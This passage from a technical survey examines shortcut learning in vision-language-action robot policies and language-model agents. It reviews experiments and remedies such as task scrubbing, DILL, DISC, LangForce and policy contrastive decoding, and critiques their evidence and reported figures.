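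Most of these robot policies learn by imitating demonstrations, not from reward, but much of the argument about shortcuts still applies. Researchers still train them on a finite number of instances, often with only 50 or 100 demonstrations per task. A shortcut can still add almost nothing to the loss, which is now imitation loss, and the conditional mutual information bound keeps the increase small wherever the scene reveals the instruction. Images and instructions also still pass through shared layers that can encode irrelevant details of the scene.

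The explanation of why training would favour the shortcut applies less well to robot policies trained on demonstrations. These policies have no critic to make the representation encode details of each instance. Demonstrations also contain the right action for rare instructions, so a policy can't get stuck for lack of exploration. Robot experiments can therefore test whether spurious correlations hurt transfer, but they are poor evidence that learning from reward causes the problem.

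### An agent told to collect a coin

An early example comes from CoinRun, the platform game that Bertran and colleagues used to study memorised levels. In *Guide Your Agent with Adaptive Multimodal Rewards*, Changyeon Kim, Seo and colleagues (2023) trained policies on 500 recorded runs by an expert agent. In these runs, the coin was always at the far right of the level, and the instruction was always "The goal is to collect the coin." When they moved the coin to random places in new levels, a policy with a pretrained encoder for images and text often ran to the end of the level and missed the coin.

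Because the instruction never changed, it contained no information about what to do. "Go to the coin" and "go to the far right" fit the recorded runs equally well, and only prior knowledge of the word "coin" could favour the first. The experiment therefore shows that this pretrained encoder did not supply enough of that knowledge, but it does not show that the policy ignored an instruction it needed in training.

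Scores in CoinRun can also hide the problem. The same policy still reached 64 per cent of an expert's success rate when the instruction named a blue gem placed at random, possibly because an agent that runs right often bumps into the gem. It reached 21 per cent in a maze, where running in one direction doesn't help. In the maze, it had to find a red diagonal line among similar objects, after training only on yellow ones.

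Kim and colleagues' remedy was to give the policy a running score of how well the current image matches the instruction. The score comes from CLIP, a pretrained model that turns images and texts into comparable vectors:

r(o, t) = cosine similarity of image vector(o) and text vector(t).

The score rises as the agent nears the object in the instruction, wherever that object is. With this score, the policy reached 63 per cent of the expert's success rate when the coin moved, and 72 per cent when the researchers also tuned CLIP on the recorded runs. When they replaced CLIP with a smaller model trained only on those runs, the figure was 62 per cent. Pretraining helped, but the smaller model also did worse in training, so part of the difference comes from less skill at the game.

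### Camera views that contradict the instruction

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, planted a spurious correlation between camera angle and task in the training data of several vision-language-action models. They chose two tasks from LIBERO in which a simulated robot arm picks up one of two bowls, and filmed each task from its own camera angle. At test time, they paired the instruction for one task with the camera angle of the other. They counted a trial as a shortcut if the gripper first closed nearer to the wrong bowl.

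The table shows the results for the largest difference in camera angle, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | Success, usual angle | Success, crossed angle | Shortcuts, crossed angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% |
| MiniVLA | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |
| SmolVLA with an older vision-language model | 37% | 4% | 45% |
| SmolVLA without pretraining on actions | 34% | 4% | 17% |

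π0 and π0.5 have extensive pretraining, yet they almost always performed the task that went with the camera angle. They could do both tasks and the instruction told them which one to do, so neither a lack of skill nor missing information explains the result. As in CoinRun, however, the training data gave them no reason to prefer the instruction, because the angle identified the task just as well. The experiment measures which of two equally good clues a model comes to rely on, and a weaker correlation in an ordinary dataset may do less harm.

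SmolVLA took no shortcuts but still failed 90 per cent of the crossed tests, perhaps because the combination of view and task was unfamiliar. Judged by success rate alone, it would have looked almost as bad as π0.

SmolVLA is also much smaller than π0 and π0.5, so a larger model isn't necessarily safer. When Gerigk and colleagues gave SmolVLA the vision-language model that π0 uses, it became the most shortcut-prone SmolVLA variant. A version with Qwen2.5-VL, which had the best general benchmark scores of the vision-language models tested, also took many shortcuts. All these variants trained on the same demonstrations, so the correlation in the data can't be the only cause. Pretraining on actions seems to help, judging by the last row of the table, but the 17 per cent there has a standard deviation of 28 points. One run with shortcuts in half its episodes and two runs with none would produce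 roughly those figures.

Every model was affected by at least one cue. In training on a real robot, a purple cup and a blue towel in the background always appeared with the instruction "left", and a green cup without the towel always appeared with "right". When the researchers made these cues conflict with the instructions, SmolVLA followed the cues in 27.5 per cent of episodes, and its variant with the older vision-language model did so in every episode.

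### Where the cue enters the network

Gerigk and colleagues also looked for the shortcut inside the models. Let h be the average vector that a model's last layer produces for the action. They computed one typical vector c_task from normal episodes of the task in the instruction, and another, c_cue, from normal episodes with the camera angle in view. For a crossed episode, the action margin is

m = ( ‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖ ) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖.

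The margin runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when the vector is closer to what the camera angle suggests. Across 21 combinations of model and camera difference, models with a higher margin tended to take more shortcuts (a rank correlation of 0.83), even though computing the margin needs only the first image of each episode and no robot movement.

The researchers then used attention knockout, which stops the part of the network that produces actions from attending to one source, such as the images or the instruction, in a single layer. The effect of that source is

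Δm = m with the source − m without it.

If the margin is 0.6 normally and 0.1 without the images, then Δm is 0.5, which means the images pushed the action towards the shortcut. The researchers applied this measure to three models, and in all of them the images pushed towards the shortcut in early layers. In SmolVLA, the instruction strongly counteracted this in later layers. In the models that took shortcuts, this correction was weak, and the later layers sometimes added to the error.

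This fits part of Peng and colleagues' diagnosis, since irrelevant information enters the representation that determines the action. But it also enters SmolVLA's, and SmolVLA used no shortcuts in this test. How the later layers use the information seems to matter more than whether it is present. This conclusion rests on only three models, and a knockout puts the network in a state that did not occur in training, which could have side effects.

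### Colours, positions and steps in new combinations

A policy can also use the instruction but interpret it incorrectly. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) introduced BeTTER, a benchmark that recombines familiar parts of a task. In its coffee-making task, the robot has to pick one of two objects, so guessing would succeed 50 per cent of the time. The instruction identifies the correct object either by position ("top" or "bottom") or by colour ("red" or "blue"). The test pairs each instruction with arrangements that it wasn't paired with during training. Every object and location is familiar, so the robot has already learned the movements it needs.

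| Model | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" | "Blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |

GR00T-N1.6 did far worse than guessing on colours, so it must have learned something systematic. In training, "red" had gone with a downward movement, and the robot still moved down when the red object was at the top. The policy used the word to select a movement instead of to identify an object, which is a version of using the text as a game label. Being-H0.5 tended to take the upper object whatever the instruction, and π0.5 often stalled. All the scores are multiples of 5, which suggests about 20 trials each, and with so few trials π0.5's results are hard to distinguish from guessing.

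The models also failed to recombine steps. They trained on packing a burger and then either fries or a drink. When told to pack fries and then a drink, π0.5 succeeded in 5 per cent of trials, GR00T-N1.6 in 15 per cent and Being-H0.5 in none, compared with averages of 52 to 58 per cent on the familiar sequences. The robots usually reached for the burger, which had come first in every demonstration. In another test, the table held one burger at the start instead of two. The models then skipped the burger, apparently because fries had always come next when a single burger remained.

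The researchers blame the small size and low image resolution of models that have to control a robot in real time. They found that a vision-language model with 2 billion weights answered questions about spatial relations much less accurately than one with 8 billion. But they didn't test robot policies of both sizes on the recombined tasks, and SmolVLA's resistance to the camera shortcut suggests that smaller models don't always rely more on shortcuts.

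### Why ordinary benchmarks missed the problem

Many standard tests don't require the robot to use the instruction. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on LIBERO without instructions and compared it with one trained with them.

| LIBERO task set | With instructions | Images only |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
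| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first three sets, each scene has only one task, so a policy can succeed by recognising the scene, but in Goal, several tasks share a scene. On 24 tasks from another benchmark, RoboCasa, the policy without instructions succeeded in 44.6 per cent of trials and the normal policy in 47.8 per cent.

Lian and colleagues conclude that standard models often ignore language, but a policy that never received instructions can show only that a shortcut is available, not that a normal policy takes it. The normal policy's 97.4 per cent on Goal shows that it uses instructions when the training data require it. Tests with conflicting or recombined cues are needed to determine what it does in scenes where instructions are optional.

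LIBERO scores also do not show the benefit of pretraining. In the BeTTER experiments, a policy without pretraining scored 97.4 per cent on LIBERO, and one pretrained on both robot data and general image-and-text data scored 97.2. On CALVIN, where the test environment differs from the training environments, the same two policies completed an average of 3.67 and 4.09 out of five tasks in a row. Pretraining therefore improves transfer modestly.

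### Generating the policy from the instruction

Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DISC*, changed the architecture so that the network that sees the scene never receives the instruction. A second network, called a hypernetwork, reads the instruction and outputs the weights of a small policy, which then chooses actions from images and the robot's own position:

θ = H(instruction)

a = π(o; θ)

The hypernetwork first produces rough weights and then corrects them in several learned steps, because a network's many weights have to fit together. Ren and colleagues argue that ordinary policies can map scenes directly to actions because most of their weights are the same for every task. They describe their separation as a "structural guarantee" against this direct mapping.

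The guarantee doesn't hold, because the hypernetwork could learn to output the same weights for every instruction, and the robot would then act on the scene alone. More generally, for a fixed instruction t, any ordinary policy f(o, t), even one full of shortcuts, is a function from observations to actions, and a large enough generated network can compute it. The design therefore doesn't rule out any behaviour an ordinary policy could show, although it may make some harder to learn.

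The generated weights can also encode correlations specific to one instruction. If the cup stood on the left in every demonstration of "put the cup on the shelf", the hypernetwork could produce a policy that reaches left for that instruction wherever the cup is. GR00T-N1.6 did something similar with the word "red". The hypernetwork generates only about 0.74 million weights, far fewer than there are in the ResNet-18 network that processes the images, so the image features must come from weights that all tasks share.

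DISC nevertheless succeeded in 94.3 per cent of trials on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 tasks, compared with 86.6 for the next-best policy without pretraining, 91.6 for π0 and 95.7 for π0.5. DISC had trained on these tasks and was tested with new starting positions, so the score measures transfer to new layouts but not to new instructions.

π0.5 does seem to have used a shortcut on one task in this set, which was to turn on the stove and put the frying pan on it. It succeeded in only 30 per cent of trials in one kitchen and 60 per cent in another, while DISC succeeded in 92 and 96 per cent. π0.5 sometimes put the pan on the stove without turning the stove on, which was a separate task in the same scene.

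Ren and colleagues also tested a real robot on nine tasks that share one scene. Only the instruction determines which of three fruits the robot has to put into which of three containers. They report averages of 86.4 per cent for DISC and 78.5 per cent for Octo, the best conventional policy, but the nine individual scores average 86.3 and 79.2, so the lead is about 7 points. Octo did better on three of the tasks.

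This test can't show that DISC's lead comes from avoiding visual shortcuts. A policy that ignored the instruction could succeed on at most one task in nine (11 per cent), so Octo must have used the instructions too. Ren and colleagues observed that Octo often reached the right place but held its gripper at the wrong angle. Imprecise control explains this at least as well as the visual shortcut they infer. All nine combinations also appeared in training. Holding back a few, such as the green apple in the red bowl, would test whether DISC can combine words in new ways.

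DISC's results with new wording are mixed. Ren and colleagues retrained the policies with 50 paraphrases of each instruction and tested them on other paraphrases. DISC still had the highest score on LIBERO-90, at 85.4 per cent, but this was 9 points below its score with the standard wording. Octo's score fell by only 4 points, to 80.6 per cent. On another benchmark, Meta-World, neither policy's score fell by more than half a point.

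### Changing the objective or the order of training

LangForce keeps a conventional architecture and changes what training optimises. It compares the policy with one that sees only the images v, and it is meant to favour actions that reveal the instruction ℓ:

log [ π(a | v, ℓ) / p(a | v) ] = log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v).

Suppose the instruction can be inferred with certainty from the arm's movement in the kitchen where 95 per cent of demonstrations put the cup on the shelf and 5 per cent put it in the sink. Following the rare sink instruction, which a policy relying on a visual shortcut would get wrong, then scores log₂(1/0.05) ≈ 4.3 bits, while following the shelf instruction scores only 0.07 bits.

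The term that Lian and colleagues actually train on is different. They add 64 learned vectors to the input, which collect information for the action. If these vectors come before the instruction, they can attend only to the images. The term rewards the model when such image-only vectors help it to predict the instruction:

log p(ℓ | v, image-only vectors) − log p(ℓ | v).

But vectors computed from the images can't contain any information about the instruction that isn't already in the images. With exact probabilities, the two parts would be equal and the term would always be zero. The term therefore can't measure how much the action depends on the instruction, which the derivation requires it to do.

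The method did raise success on SimplerEnv, which uses a simulator to test policies trained on real-robot data, from 55.2 to 66.5 per cent, though the learned vectors alone accounted for only 2.3 points of this. On a real robot picking up vegetables, it rose from 59 to 81 per cent. One possible reason is that the extra term preserves the model's language ability. Lian and colleagues found that after ordinary training on robot data, the model produced gibberish in conversation, whereas a model trained with LangForce could still solve a mathematics problem.

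Xu and colleagues compared LangForce with their own method, APT, which trains the action part of the model on images alone before adding language. They tested both on LIBERO-PRO, which either swaps the positions of objects and keeps the instruction, or keeps the scene and changes the instruction to name a different object in it. The table gives success rates averaged over four sets of tasks.

| Policy | Objects swapped | Different object named |
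|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 21% | 1% |
| LangForce | 7% | 21% |
| APT | 27% | 28% |

LangForce responded to new instructions much better than π0.5 but performed worse when objects moved. Xu and colleagues suggest that it relies too heavily on language and gives too little weight to visual input. A policy that had learned to link words to movements would fail in this way, because it would go to the old position when it received the old instruction. Making a policy depend more on the text can thus replace one shortcut with another.

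Xu and colleagues also support their argument from information limits, which lacked evidence, with a separate pick-and-place test. They trained the same architecture with and without the initial images-only stage. This stage raised success from 56 to 84 per cent with unseen objects, and from 66 to 92 per cent with unseen containers. The order of training seems to matter, but APT's scores on LIBERO-PRO are still low, so most of the problem remains.

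### Changing the visual features

Gerigk and colleagues' remedy, task scrubbing, makes it harder for the policy to recognise the task from the images. During training, a small classifier learns to predict the task from the visual features. Its gradient is reversed before it reaches the visual part of the model, which trains that part to make the classifier fail. The policy still needs a reliable clue to the task, and the instruction, which is unchanged, provides one.

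With crossed camera angles, scrubbing raised π0's success from 0 to 48 per cent and cut its shortcut rate from 99 per cent to zero, without a meaningful loss at the usual angle. For π0.5, scrubbing worked in only two of three runs, and success at the usual angle fell from 66 to 45 per cent. SmolVLA's success with crossed angles rose from 10 to 73 per cent, even though it had taken no shortcuts before scrubbing. So scrubbing must also help in some other way, perhaps by making the features less sensitive to the camera.

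After training, a new classifier could still identify the task from the visual features. Scrubbing had changed how the policy used this information without removing it, so a policy can transfer well even when its representation contains the irrelevant cue. This is evidence against the idea behind CRL's first penalty, that a representation has to be invariant.

These results may somewhat overstate how well scrubbing works, because Gerigk and colleagues chose the scrubbing strength for each model partly by how well that model did in the crossed tests, using one training run. They also used only two tasks at a time, and the method needs a label for each task.

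Junghyun Kim, Ngseo Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, took a different approach, which they call DILL. They first train an encoder on pairs of video clips. Two copies of the same clip with different camera angles, lighting or backgrounds should get similar vectors, and different clips should get different ones. For a clip's vector z and its altered copy z⁺, the encoder minimises

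−log [ exp(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(z, zₖ⁺)/τ) ],

where sim is cosine similarity, the sum runs over the altered copies of all clips in the batch, and τ is a constant. The resulting vector should describe what is happening in the clip but not how it looks. The robot policy then learns to predict the vector of the next few moments and uses this prediction to choose its action.

The team tested DILL in simulation with swapped camera angles. Shortcut degree is the share of episodes in which the robot did the task paired with the camera angle.

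| Policy | Success | Shortcut degree |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0 | 0.73 |
| Predicts ordinary video features | 0 | 0.65 |
| Predicts invariant features | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| Full DILL | 0.58 | 0.05 |

Predicting the future helped little unless the prediction left out the camera angle. A test on a real robot supports this. DILL raised success with swapped cues from 29.7 to 80.2 per cent, while a version that predicted the invariant features of the present instead of the future reached 83.3 per cent. Neither version took any shortcuts. The gain therefore came from invariance, and predicting the future added at most a little robustness to shadows, clutter and other visual changes.

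DILL's training objectives help beyond the benefit of more varied data. On a benchmark with altered cameras, lighting, backgrounds and image noise, DILL succeeded in 69.1 per cent of trials, while a policy trained on the same altered videos without those objectives succeeded in 38.2 per cent. The two did equally well on unaltered images. But the researchers have to specify in advance what the policy should ignore, and they included camera angle. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that DILL doesn't address misleading object layouts or wording, so it probably wouldn't stop a robot from moving down in response to the word "red".

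### Correcting a trained policy

Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models*, left the trained policy alone and corrected its choice of action. Their method runs the policy twice, once on the real image o and once on an image ô from which other software has erased the target object. Whatever the policy would do without the object must come from something else, such as the background. The corrected policy is

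π*(a | ℓ, o) ∝ π(a | ℓ, o) × [ π(a | ℓ, o) / π(a | ℓ, ô) ]^α,

where α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a policy goes left with a probability of 0.6 when it sees the object and 0.75 when it doesn't. With α = 1, the weights for left and right are 0.6 × 0.6/0.75 = 0.48 and 0.4 × 0.4/0.25 = 0.64, so the robot now prefers to go right.

In simulation, this raised average success from 16.8 to 25.3 per cent for OpenVLA and from 63.9 to 69.6 per cent for π0. (The gains of 50.6 and 8.9 per cent that Wu and colleagues report are relative to the original scores.) The method works with existing policies without retraining. However, a person or an object detector has to find the target first, so part of understanding the instruction happens outside the policy. The correction also can't help much if the policy's habit depends on seeing the target itself.

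### Language models as agents

Researchers train many language-model agents in text worlds by reinforcement learning, so the argument about reward applies to them too. The observation, the goal and the action are all text, so the model doesn't have to link words to symbols on a grid, but it can still rely on features of the text unrelated to the task.

*Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (2024) studied one such feature, the format of the prompt. It presented the same goals and observations in several formats, so the best possible policy earns the same reward with each. But a model trained on one format succeeded with that format and failed with others. The paper calls this prompt overfitting, meaning that a trained policy's expected reward is significantly lower with some other format.

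This is a fairly clean rewording test because a pretrained language model can usually understand the same facts in different layouts, so unfamiliar language is a less likely cause of the failure than it would be for a small policy. The format was constant during training, so the reward did not discourage the model from depending on it. The obvious remedy is to vary the format in training, as DISC did with paraphrases.

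Language-model agents seem to transfer better to new environments that resemble the ones they trained in. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) trained a small language model, with 1.5 billion weights, on household tasks in the text game ALFWorld. It used GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts at a task and reinforces the better ones. The model succeeded in 66.7 per cent of unseen ALFWorld environments, but in only 5.7 per cent of tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Elsewhere in the paper, GRPO reaches 70.0 per cent on ALFWorld and 60.6 per cent on WebShop when the model is trained and tested on the same benchmark, so the loss within ALFWorld looks small and the loss on WebShop very large.

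The low shopping score may have a cause other than a shortcut, because shopping requires different actions and knowledge. A model that had learned to read household tasks perfectly might still not know how to search for a product. Comparing this score with the model's shopping score before any training would show whether training in ALFWorld had made it worse at shopping or had merely failed to help.

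The same researchers also trained the model to predict how the environment would respond to its actions. This raised success to 76.3 per cent in unseen ALFWorld environments and to 10.8 per cent in WebShop. With correct examples of what follows an action, the model scored 77.9 per cent on ALFWorld. With corrupted examples, it scored between 69.8 and 72.2 per cent, hardly better than with GRPO alone. As in Messenger, learning how the world works seems to help an agent transfer, although these results don't show whether it weakens a shortcut or teaches the model something new.

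*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) examines transfer between different text worlds more systematically. The researchers train each model in one of four environments (ALFWorld, WebShop, a science laboratory and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban) and test it in the other three. They identify two properties of the training environment as the main influences on transfer: how much information its descriptions contain and how much planning it requires. Neither is a spurious correlation, so a language-model agent can fail in a new world for reasons that removing instance-specific information would not fix.
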